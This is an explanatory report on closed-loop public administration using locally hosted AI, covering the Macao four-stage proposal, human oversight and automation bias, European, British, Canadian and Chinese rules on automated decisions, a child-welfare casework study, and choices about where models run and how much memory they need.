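# Locally Run AI and Human Officials in Closed-Loop Public Administration

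## What a closed loop in government is

In a closed loop, the people running a process use the results of each decision to change later ones. Public bodies have always run some loops by hand. For example, a tax office might notice that half its taxpayers misread a form, and rewrite it. Several governments are now building closed loops around artificial intelligence. Software sorts incoming complaints, claims or sensor readings and suggests or makes a decision, and the outcome becomes part of the data used for the next decision. Some of these governments run the software on computers they control and have officials approve, correct or overrule it at chosen points. This is meant to make government faster and cheaper while keeping someone accountable for its decisions.

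### One flooded street

A city's response to a flooded street shows how the loop works. The city senses the problem when a resident sends a photograph of water over the kerb outside a school and a gauge in the storm drain below shows the level rising. Software or a clerk interprets those signals by working out where the street is, whether the cause is rain or a burst pipe, how bad it is, and whether eleven other messages describe the same water. The city then decides whether to send a crew, close the road, or wait for the rain to stop. It acts by sending a crew to clear the drain, and it observes the result by checking the gauge or asking the resident whether the water has gone. Finally, it revises how it handles such floods. The drain may have blocked three times since spring and need more frequent cleaning, or the software may have ranked the message low because the resident wrote "the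 road is a river" and never used the word "flood".

The cleaning schedule and the software have to be fixed separately, and it is easy to fix only one. If a city corrects its software after every storm but never changes the schedule, it will get better at sending crews to a blocked drain, but the same drain will keep getting blocked.

A one-way process stops much earlier. The office logs the message, forwards it to the drainage department, thanks the resident and closes the file. It may reply very quickly, but nobody there learns whether the street drained. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford, 2018) separates a system's outputs from its impacts for this reason. The reply is an output and the dry street is an impact, and an office can score well on outputs while failing completely on impacts.

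Their model of the loop adapts John Boyd's older military cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A trained model processes input data, and its output and an official's judgement together lead to a decision, an action, and feedback data on the action's effects. Developers may add this feedback to the examples they use to retrain the model. In the flood, the trained model has only its input data, while the official may also be able to look out of the window. An official who has worked in the district for ten years knows that the underpass fills before any gauge registers it. Preece and colleagues call such things "unknown knowns", meaning that they are outside the machine's scope but within the person's. They are a large part of the case for keeping a person in the process.

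The components of a closed loop are all familiar, and the harder task is connecting them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the country's planning commission, list most of them as ordinary uses for government departments: sensors that monitor drainage and raise alerts with a suggested response according to severity, software that ranks and dispatches incoming calls and work orders, and a channel for users' feedback on the models.

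### The Macao proposal

A detailed recent attempt to join them comes from Macao, a small, very densely populated Chinese territory. Cheong, Seng and Li (2026) set out a design in *From Data Perception to Intelligent Decision-Making* on behalf of the Macao Association for Internet Research. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference (2026) produced the work through its think-tank programme and published it on 8 April.

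The design addresses three problems. The first is that general-purpose language models may fit local language and law poorly. They learn mostly from English or Chinese text online, while Macao has a civil-law system inherited from Portugal, legislates in Chinese and Portuguese, and has residents who speak Cantonese. Cheong and colleagues worry that such a model will confuse legal definitions from different systems and mislead residents about the rules, or will miss the order in which several departments must approve something. The worry is reasonable, but their evidence is indirect. They cite a study in which a British medical model performed poorly in Vietnamese hospitals, which supports the general point that models perform worse outside the setting they were developed for but does not measure how poorly they interpret Macao's statutes.

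The next problems are separate databases and slow response. Each department keeps its own system, so the drainage office may hold the gauge readings, the transport office the road closures and the hotline the complaints, with nobody seeing all three during the storm. *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, similarly finds that public services remain too reactive and too fragmented. The OECD's *Building human-centred and proactive government services in the digital age* reports more specifically that ministries have made progress in combining data within their own policy areas, but that this work rarely extends to other organisations.

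The remaining problems are security and data sovereignty, meaning control over where data is stored and whose law governs it. The association's surveys found that 52% of Macao's civil servants use generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like), compared with 45% of residents and 37% of businesses. About 27% of government departments restrict their staff's use of AI tools, and fear of data leaks was the leading reason, at 22%. Use is therefore common and restrictions vary by department, but we can't tell how many officials use AI against the rules, because one figure counts people and the other counts departments. The 52% figure is not high by international standards. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries.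 Over 70% used AI, but only 18% thought governments were using it effectively. That survey asked about AI in general, not just generative AI, which may explain some of the gap with Macao.

To address these problems, Cheong and colleagues propose a cycle of four stages: Listen, Engage, Create and Action. The last column of the table below applies the stages to the flood.

| Stage | What the AI does | What officials do | On the flooded street |
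|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | Collects posts from news sites, social media and forums around the clock, tags them, gauges their tone and raises alerts | Receive the alerts | The system groups posts about water near the school |
| Engage | Answers routine questions about procedures by itself; flags complaints, legal questions and emotional cases | Deal with the flagged cases; send out surveys and polls | An official takes up the resident's complaint |
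| Create | Drafts replies, notices and briefs in Macao's official format; translates | Edit and finalise the text | The AI drafts a road-closure notice and an official approves it |
| Action | Puts hotline, online and event data on one display; picks out problems that recur across departments | Decide, and correct the AI's drafts and suggestions | Officials see that the drain keeps blocking and change the cleaning schedule |

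According to the paper, the officials' corrections close this loop. The system marks each correction and uses it for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples from a particular task. As a safeguard, the system also attaches the legal source to every policy explanation in the background. If it finds no clear support in its store of local documents, it produces nothing and calls for an official.

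However, officials' corrections are a narrow kind of feedback. When an official rewrites a draft notice, the correction records that the official disliked the draft, but not whether the street is still flooded. In the Macao design, officials would learn about continued flooding mainly through Listen, if residents complain again, or through a survey, if somebody thinks to send one. Residents who have given up complaining look the same as residents whose street is dry. Observation is the purpose of the design but also its weakest part, because nobody in the four stages has ongoing responsibility for checking the street.

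The proposal allows for revising policy as well as software. It calls for departments to move from handling individual cases to fixing their source, as in the cleaning-schedule repair. It also reports results from its own projects, including gains in speed and a festival where the system picked up early complaints.

### Two meanings of "local"

The title of the Macao proposal includes the phrase "localized AI", which is easy to misread because a system can be local in two independent ways. It can run on computing that the public body controls, either in its own building or in a restricted cloud environment. It can also be adapted to the place's language, law and procedures, wherever it runs. A city could run an unmodified general-purpose model in its town hall, keeping all its data on site, and still get confident but wrong answers about Portuguese-derived property law. It could also rent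 a well-adapted system that runs on servers in another country.

Guangzhou, in southern China, is an example of hosting. Its municipal government describes putting a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the city's own extranet, a private network. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, a list of AI uses across the city's departments, includes an example of adaptation. It presents a labour-dispute system as a closed loop covering advice before a dispute, tracking during it and supervision afterwards, and states that other provinces could adopt the system with only local adaptation.

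Cheong and colleagues mostly mean adaptation. Their technical plan centres on a bilingual store of Macao's laws, procedures and terminology, and they advise other cities to "swap the library, not the core". They are wary of running all government AI privately, which they argue may cost too much and hinder the flow of data, and they would reserve strict isolation for confidential material.

The two are easily confused because the same technology serves both. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), governments may prefer such models because they can run them in contained environments, customise them to local languages and procedures, and depend less on a single vendor. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues,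 2026) points out that open weights can allow a public body to process sensitive data where a proprietary model does not, but that this does not imply the body uses them that way. The Cyberspace Administration of China tells counties, in principle, to use the models and computing of the government above them and not to build their own, so a county's system may suit the county well but be controlled by a higher level of government.

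### Where the person stands

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve, correct or take a decision before it has effect. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses the test that nothing happens without a human's approval, which suits decisions with long gaps between them. In the weaker human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. This arrangement is for cases where human decisions would come too slowly. An automatic floodgate might be one, but a person plainly has time to decide whether to compensate the owner of a flooded shop.

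*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents human supervision as a way to handle larger volumes while maintaining accountability. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is much more doubtful. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects the assumption that a supervised decision is no longer automated, because supervisors are prone to automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. If an operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS would have the public body presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

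The doubters offer the better starting point because they judge human involvement by what the person does rather than by job title. In an assisted decision, an official decides after seeing an AI output. An automated decision has no meaningful human involvement, and a bored supervisor watching a dashboard does not count as such involvement. The Chinese guidelines prescribe a "supportive" role for large models, which calls for similar caution because an office can comply on paper while its staff approve whatever appears on the screen.

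AI-in-the-loop is the term most likely to cause confusion, since people use it in nearly opposite senses. In the Macao proposal, it covers the stages that AI carries out, such as filtering posts and drafting replies, and includes answering routine questions with no official involved. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a system in which the human is in control and the AI only assists, as when software reminds a doctor that a patient has diabetes. The paper uses human-in-the-loop for a system in which the AI decides and people give it labels and corrections.

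Their distinction affects how a system should be tested. Natarajan and colleagues argue that if the machine decides, it is fair to measure the machine's accuracy. If the official decides, the test has to measure how the official and the machine perform together, and whether the AI improved on what the official did before. A city buying a system under either label would do well to ask the supplier who makes the decision rather than rely on the label.

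### Three aims that pull apart

Supporters claim that these arrangements improve accountability, responsiveness and efficiency. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, face judgement on it and bear the consequences. Rystrøm and colleagues note that AI strains accountability because responsibility might fall on the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. Responsiveness is how quickly and appropriately government acts on what residents need and say. Efficiency is what the public gets for the staff time and money spent. All three can improve together, and probably will when the workload is light.

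Suppose a storm brings 240 flood reports in an hour, and the two officials on duty need three minutes for each. The work would take them six hours, and the last resident in the queue would hear back around midnight. The Macao rule that every complaint goes to a person would produce this queue if applied to each report separately. So the city lets software merge the duplicates, which reduces the 240 reports to 60 incidents. The officials then finish in an hour and a half, at a lower cost.

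Merging reports can hide problems from officials. Software has folded 180 reports into other people's files, and if it is wrong about 5% of those, nine residents have a problem that no official has looked at. One of them may have sewage coming up through the floor, filed as rainwater in the next street. It is unclear who should explain such a mistake, since the officials never saw the report and whoever chose the software had no knowledge of the street.

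The city could respond even faster by dispatching crews automatically. But with 60 incidents and eight crews, a ranking formula would then determine whose street is served last. Having an official approve the list restores accountability only if the official has time to disagree, and an official who approves 60 incidents in ten minutes has ten seconds for each. The EDPS observes that public bodies and companies typically adopt these systems for speed, while the people overseeing them need time to intervene. Choosing different software does not remove this conflict.

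Observation costs money too. Visiting each of the 60 streets to confirm that it has drained, at half an hour a visit, takes 30 hours of staff time and produces no new repairs that night. The visits look like waste in a budget, so a city trying to be more efficient will be tempted to cut them first. If it does, the process becomes one-way again, though with better software at the start.

### How far such systems have spread

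Governments now commonly use AI, but closed loops are much harder to count. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that by early March 2025 the Chinese think tank Zhiding had counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek's models, within two months of the release of the R1 model. Guiyang used DeepSeek for its city hotline and emergency dispatch. By February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, reported in *政府数智化转型发展研究报告* (2026) that government large models covered all provincial-level regions, though this shows little about how extensively each region uses them. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, and about half were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal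 government* (2026). Across the OECD, 35 of 36 countries with data use AI somewhere in government, and 27 use it in public services. The parts that would close the loop are less common. The OECD found that only ten of the 36 measure any impact of their AI uses, and eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

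## Sorting decisions into automated, assisted and human

A public body should settle which decisions software may take before it buys any software, because that choice determines what the software has to do and how many officials the office still needs. It can sort decisions by type first and set the thresholds for individual cases later.

### A sorting procedure

The first step is to split a service into its individual decisions. Housing benefit, for example, involves dozens of them, such as whether a form is complete, how much of the rent counts, whether a change in income looks odd, and whether to stop paying. Granting and refusing should be listed as separate decisions even when one form covers both, because a mistaken grant costs the public some money, whereas somebody refused by mistake may lose their home.

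Staff then answer four questions about each line.

| Question | Answer that favours software | Answer that favours an official |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is an error, and can the office undo it? | A few days' delay that a forwarded message puts right | Lost income, housing or custody, which back-payment may not repair |
| How much discretion does the law leave? | Anyone who meets the listed conditions is entitled | Someone must judge what is "reasonable" or in a child's interest |
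| Where are the facts? | In records the office already holds and trusts | With people, so someone has to ask |
| Can the person contest the result? | Yes, easily, before it does harm | Only afterwards, or never, because they will not hear of it |

If all four answers favour software, the office can automate the decision. If an error would be serious, discretion is wide and the facts have to come from people, the decision should be human, meaning that an official makes it without AI output on what the outcome should be, although software may still fetch the file. All other decisions should be assisted.

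Averaging the answers into a single score would let three easy answers hide a hard one. For example, a tax penalty may follow a fixed formula, rest on filed accounts and carry a right of appeal, but still be large enough to close a shop. The office can also change some of the answers. Giving notice and waiting two weeks before acting, for example, makes a decision much easier to contest and may be cheaper than adding a reviewer.

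### Where the law draws the line

Lawyers then have to check the sorted list, and what they find will depend on the country.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the article is worded as an individual right but operates as a general ban. The ban has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. A benefits office will usually need a law that authorises its automated decisions, since claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent when they need the money.

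The ban may loosen. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the European Commission has tried to change the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. On 21 October, member states agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position only opens negotiations (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing article still applies in December 2026.

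Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22, without retroactive effect. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the official text, *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A public body may now take significant decisions this way if it informs people about them, lets them make representations, provides human intervention on request, and lets them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, where the body needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a law or contract. Ministers can also declare by regulation, without a new Act, that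 a given arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Levitina notes that the people overseeing such systems must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start of these duties has been postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use on the new date, the duties apply only if their design later changes significantly. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A closed-loop system might have to comply sooner if a regulator decided that a round of retraining had changed its design significantly.

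Canada's federal rules come closest to the procedure above. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, from brief, reversible effects at Level I to irreversible ones at Level IV. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The directive does not bind provinces or cities.

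China's rule that government models stay "supportive" does not distinguish minor decisions from serious ones. For services to the public, the Cyberspace Administration of China lists manual review as one possible safeguard, alongside automatic risk controls and cross-checks between several models. A department could arguably use only the other two and have nobody read the output. The document is also, by its own description, a basic reference, which makes it weaker than a statute that residents can rely on in court.

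### What makes involvement meaningful

In Europe and Britain, then, a great deal hangs on one adjective. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has given the fullest account of it. Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
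- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. In August 2026, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account.

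A manager's signature does not by itself stop a decision from counting as automated. Suppose a system prints a list of 300 suspended benefits every Monday and a manager signs it. The manager has the authority to remove names but never does, and has read none of the claimants' files. Because the same 300 people would lose the same money if the list went out unsigned, the law treats all 300 suspensions as automated decisions.

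European regulators take a similar view. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes a little further than the manager's case, adding that even a conscientious reviewer may not be enough if the office gives them no opportunity to consider anything beyond the data the algorithm used.

Buying the judgement from an outside supplier does not keep it from being an automated decision either. Rijo recounts the SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score produced by a company can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A supplier's fraud-risk score looks much the same if caseworkers almost always follow it.

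Organisations often seem to label decisions "assisted" when they are effectively automated. When the ICO looked at recruitment, many employers described their tools as decision support, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to inconsistent practice more generally. A city that labels its decisions "assisted" should therefore expect to have to prove that a person was meaningfully involved, and the ICO wants organisations to record how the person was involved.

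Under the British rules, a claimant may have fewer specific rights when an official takes part in a decision than when none does. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the Article 22C safeguards stop applying once human involvement is meaningful, even if the AI heavily influenced the result. Other law fills some of the gap. The authority has a duty to inquire into the system it relies on, and LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's councils, notes that many decisions with meaningful human involvement still carry review and transparency obligations. But Levitina worries that an organisation could add a reviewer and then not tell people that software was involved, and that worry seems justified. The simplest remedy is for the office to give the same notice and route of appeal for both kinds of decision.

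### What a language model could do in casework

Legal categories do not show whether the software does the work well. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) presents some evidence on casework, from work with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families longer than they needed, which intrudes on those families and keeps caseworkers from others.

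The researchers used records from 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025. Most families had a service plan listing activities, such as the parents working with a mediator. Caseworkers also wrote a note after every visit, call or email, 52,748 in all. The researchers gave a language model one activity and one note at a time. The model summarised the note, then answered yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on the activity. It was a small version of Llama 3.1 that ran offline because the notes were too sensitive to upload.

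To check the model's labels, one researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 of the families and labelled them by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones. In cases of up to 145 days, the model agreed with the hand labels on 80% of notes, but random labelling in the same proportions would have produced agreement on about half. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for these cases. It was 0.40 for cases of roughly eight to thirteen months and 0.47 for the longest ones.

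The model's extra mistakes in longer cases were mostly reports of progress that the notes did not show. Among notes that showed no work on the plan, it reported progress in 27% for short cases and 47% for the eight-to-thirteen-month group. The share of notes showing progress that it missed stayed between 13% and 15%.

Some of these errors look fixable. The researchers removed names to protect families, so the model could not tell which parent an activity referred to. It also failed to connect a hospital's acronym or the mental-health term "Form 1" with an activity about treatment. Moon and colleagues suggest that better prompts or a store of specialist knowledge would help. The much stronger open-weight models of late 2026 would probably also misread fewer notes.

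The other difficulty is that professionals could disagree about the right answer, which a better model would not settle. In one family, the plan called for the parents to see a mediator, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up doing the mediating. The agency's staff thought that frontline workers might count this as progress on the plan, while management might not. In the longest cases, the plans had also gone out of date. A parent under house arrest cannot make the planned visits, and by then the caseworker is dealing with a crisis the plan does not cover, so measuring progress against that plan is the wrong task, however accurate the model is.

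Moon and colleagues conclude that such models can help caseworkers find themes and signs of progress in large numbers of notes but should not take over the judgement. The evidence supports that division, because the model was most reliable in short, simple cases and tended to report progress that had not happened in drawn-out ones, where closing a file too early could leave a child in danger. The researchers did not intend the tool for deployment and tested it on closed cases, so nobody yet knows whether it would lead to better or faster casework. Their results also suggest that frontline staff should help fill in the sorting table, since managers may give a different account of what the decision involves.

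### Whether to reserve some decisions for people

Few people want software to make child welfare decisions such as where a child lives, but it is harder to settle how many less serious decisions an office should reserve for human officials.

One argument for keeping human officials is that they can show mercy. A rule can contain exceptions, but someone has to think of them beforehand. A tenant who misses a deadline while sitting with a dying parent may fit none of them, but an official with discretion can still accept the late form.

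Unusual facts raise a related problem. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that reads a misplaced comma as an enormous sum and flags it as fraud, though a simple check on the form would catch that error. Its better example is an address field left blank because the person's address is protected. The system may not be allowed to hold the missing fact, so more data will not solve the problem and somebody has to ask.

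People also want a hearing, and a written submission hardly counts as one unless someone who can change the result reads it. Levitina argues that the final judge of a contested automated decision cannot logically be another automated layer. The principle dates back at least to France's 1978 data protection law, which, Rijo recounts, barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's behaviour solely on automated processing.

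The counterargument is that real officials often fall short of this ideal. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that officials may have biases an algorithm lacks and may struggle to weigh many factors at once. They may also be unable to explain a decision except as a feeling. Two tenants who each have a dying parent and submit the same form late can get different answers from different officials in the same building. Reviewers may also trust the software too much or dismiss it without considering its output, though how to improve their review is a separate problem.

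People are also slow, and delay itself does harm, since a family that waits ten weeks for a sympathetic official goes ten weeks without the money. *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance*, an OECD working paper, finds that take-up of means-tested benefits is usually incomplete and that AI may get more of these benefits to people on time, but it also warns of systematically biased eligibility assessments.

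This reply is a stronger objection to reserving whole services for people than to reserving only refusals, because almost everyone who gains from speed gains from a fast approval. A sensible default is therefore to let software grant what the rules plainly allow and to send any decision that would refuse, reduce or stop something to an official. Officials will still be inconsistent, but the office can work on this by comparing how they decide similar cases.

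This default gives fast approvals to people with tidy records, who have one employer, one address and one spelling of their name. People with irregular work or foreign documents end up in the slower queue, and that queue gets longer if the office cuts staff because most cases are now automatic. An office that automates its approvals should therefore track how long everyone else waits, and who they are.

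### Three decisions through the procedure

**Sending a pothole report to a department.** If the software picks the wrong department, someone forwards the report and the repair starts a few days late. The law leaves little to judge, the photograph and location are already in the message, and the resident can report the hole again. The task therefore suits software on all four questions. Choosing a recipient also has no legal or similarly significant effect on the resident, so the European and British limits should not apply.

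The office still needs to handle other decisions separately. Ranking potholes for repair is a different decision because it determines whose street waits. A message that adds "my wheelchair tipped over and I broke my wrist" is also a possible injury claim, and a person should read it.

**Renewing a routine licence.** A market trader renewing a licence needs a paid fee, valid insurance and no open complaints. Approval fits the left-hand column on every row. Refusal takes away the trader's livelihood, and the record may not show why a requirement appears unmet, for example because the insurer updated its database late. The two outcomes should therefore be listed separately, with approvals automated and possible refusals assisted.

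The ICO counts both approving and refusing a licence as legal effects, so the rules on automated decisions can cover a British council's approvals as well as its refusals. They may not apply to a plain checklist, because the ICO does not treat the automatic application of a simple rule set by a person as a decision by the system. That reasoning does not extend to a model that predicts which traders will cause trouble.

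Officials would spend about 1,330 hours a year on 4,000 renewals at twenty minutes each. If 3,600 pass the checklist, the remaining 400 take about 130 hours. But if an old licence expires while its holder waits in the officials' queue, the software has in effect refused the renewal. The council can avoid this by keeping the old licence valid until an official decides.

Suspending a benefit by mistake can cause a claimant to miss rent. The income limit may be fixed in law, but the records often lack the facts needed to apply it. For example, a payment that looks like undeclared wages might be a repaid loan. An appeal comes after the money has stopped. Under the procedure, this is therefore an assisted decision. Software may flag the mismatch, and an official asks the claimant about it before deciding.

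Delaying suspensions to allow inquiries costs money. Suppose a data match flags 1,000 claimants and is right about 900 of them. If software suspends everyone immediately and the office needs six weeks to correct each mistake, the 100 eligible people lose a total of 600 weeks of benefit. If the office keeps paying for two weeks while officials make inquiries, and they catch every mistake, it overpays the other 900 by a total of 1,800 weeks, three times as much. Waiting is still the better policy if a week without income harms a household more than three times as much as a week's overpayment harms public finances. That seems likely for people with no savings, particularly as the office may recover part of the overpayment. If the match were right about 990 of the 1,000, the ratio would rise to 33, and the case for waiting would have to rest much more on the claimant's right to be heard.

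Six weeks may also be optimistic. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that people in the United States can lose benefits over a small discrepancy between two applications, and that those wrongly denied can go months without payment. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home-care hours for thousands of residents. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued over the cuts, found that for more than a year and a half no one on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

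Automatic suspension also carries legal risk. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, which cut off their income from the app. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers properly, and Uber has appealed. A claimant whose benefit payments stop is in much the same position as those drivers, although a benefits office may have statutory authority that Uber lacked.

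Once the official has established that the claimant was over the limit, someone still has to decide whether to recover the money at once, spread repayment over two years or waive it. An error in this decision is serious, the law often leaves the choice open, and the relevant facts, such as an illness or an eviction notice, have to come from the claimant. An official should therefore make the decision without a recommended answer on the screen.

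## Choosing where the model runs

Once an office has decided what software will do, it knows which records the software has to read. A model that forwards pothole reports processes photographs of roads, while one that helps with benefit claims processes bank statements and medical letters. Where the model runs determines who else can read those records, who can change the model, and who can switch it off.

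### Four places to run a model

An agency can rent a model from an outside company, or run one in a restricted government cloud, on its own servers, or on a network with no outside connection. The table lists these options from least control to most.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the data | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside company's service | The company, within its contract and the law | The company | The company, or a government that can give it orders |
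| A restricted government cloud | The agency, and the cloud operator if its safeguards fail or a court compels it | The agency if it loads an open-weight model, otherwise the supplier | The agency, the operator, or a government with power over the operator |
| The agency's own servers | The agency's administrators and any contractor who can log in | The agency | The agency or its own government |
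| A network with no outside connection | People with access inside that network | The agency, by carrying files in | The agency or its own government |

Renting a model is the quickest way to start, but the provider sets the terms and may change them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company now requires customer data for its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A benefits office that sent claimants' letters to Fable would have to let Anthropic keep copies for that period or negotiate an exception.

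A restricted government cloud is a part of a commercial provider's data centres that only approved users can reach. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes tools in its US government cloud that link logins to an agency's staff directory, keep departments' workspaces separate and control which data each person can open. These tools protect departments from outsiders and from each other, but Amazon still owns the machines, so the agency depends on contracts and encryption to keep Amazon out of its data.

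An agency with its own servers avoids an outside operator only if its own staff maintain them. Many agencies pay a contractor to do this, and a contractor who can log in to fix a fault can usually read the files too. Disconnecting the servers from outside networks stops the contractor from logging in remotely, but it also blocks the incoming data that a closed loop needs, such as readings from a storm-drain gauge. Someone then has to carry the readings in on a disk, or the agency has to install a link that passes data in only one direction. An isolated network therefore suits work on stored files, such as an investigation, much better than work on live complaints.

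### What "self-hosted" meant in one British department

The UK's Department for Business and Trade describes its language models as self-hosted, although they run in Amazon's cloud. According to the department's account, *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), the department feared that public AI tools would expose its confidential material on trade negotiations and businesses. Its staff wanted language models to find topics in the articles of free trade agreements, extract structured data from long documents, analyse large numbers of consultation responses and gauge the tone of parliamentary debates.

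Some teams already used open models, but only on ordinary processors. Larger models such as Llama and Mistral need graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. The data team therefore put models on Data Workspace, the department's internal analysis platform. Amazon's SageMaker service supplied the GPUs inside a private section of the cloud. The platform has no connection to the public internet, and only authorised users can access it. The data team consulted people on several projects before choosing the models, so that the projects could share them. It also wrote a small Python package that let analysts use the models from the platform.

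Fifteen people took part in the first trial, and Lambert reports strong engagement, positive feedback and no critical issues. Cost was one of the biggest challenges because GPUs are expensive and the bill rises with use. In response, the department shared the equipment between teams, tried larger models on smaller machines to see how much performance they lost, and monitored usage.

The arrangement looks sensible for this work. The department chooses the model and can keep a version for as long as it likes, without buying hardware for a trial. But Lambert gives no figures for cost, accuracy or time saved. Fifteen analysts also use a system much less heavily than a national hotline would. The department doesn't use the model to make decisions about individuals, so the trial is weak evidence for casework. If another public body describes its model as "self-hosted", a council should ask who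 owns the machines.

### Matching the host to the data

An agency can host different kinds of data in different places. The Macao proposal sorts government data into three classes. Public data, such as weather and traffic conditions, may go to a public or mixed cloud. Confidential data, such as residents' private information and law-enforcement intelligence, must stay on private, physically isolated systems. Internal data, the class between them, covers general administrative processes. Cheong and colleagues give no hosting rule for this class, though much of an office's daily paperwork would belong there. A restricted government cloud seems a reasonable default for it.

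The confidential class has the opposite problem, because its rule is too strict for some of the information it covers. A resident who reports a flooded street normally gives private information, such as a name and address. If the complaint must go straight to a physically isolated system, the software that answers residents online cannot read it. The office would have to remove the personal details first, or use a lower level of isolation for ordinary complaints and keep the strictest level for material such as police intelligence.

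A deeper weakness of sorting by class is that harmless records can become sensitive when combined. Suppose a council's internal files include a work order for extra locks at a house, a school-bus timetable with a new stop on the same road, and an invoice from a women's charity. None of these would alarm the clerk who filed it, but together they may reveal the address of a refuge for people fleeing violent partners. When three departments held the files separately, someone would have had to know where to look. A model that searches all three can work out the address for anyone who has a login and asks the right question.

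Closed loops make this more likely because they are partly meant to join up departments' records. The Cyberspace Administration of China warns government departments about leaks from combining and correlating sensitive data, and tells them to keep classified information off connected systems. An office can go further by classifying each searchable collection according to what someone could work out from the whole of it, and by limiting which collections one official may search together. It should also protect the log of questions, since a question like "Has this councillor applied for debt relief?" discloses something even if the model finds no answer.

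### How much hardware a model needs

The main constraint on running a model is memory. For the model to answer at a useful speed, all of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) generally have to fit in the GPUs' own fast memory. The space needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB. Storing each parameter less precisely saves space but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

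| Open-weight model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small version | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | about 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB |

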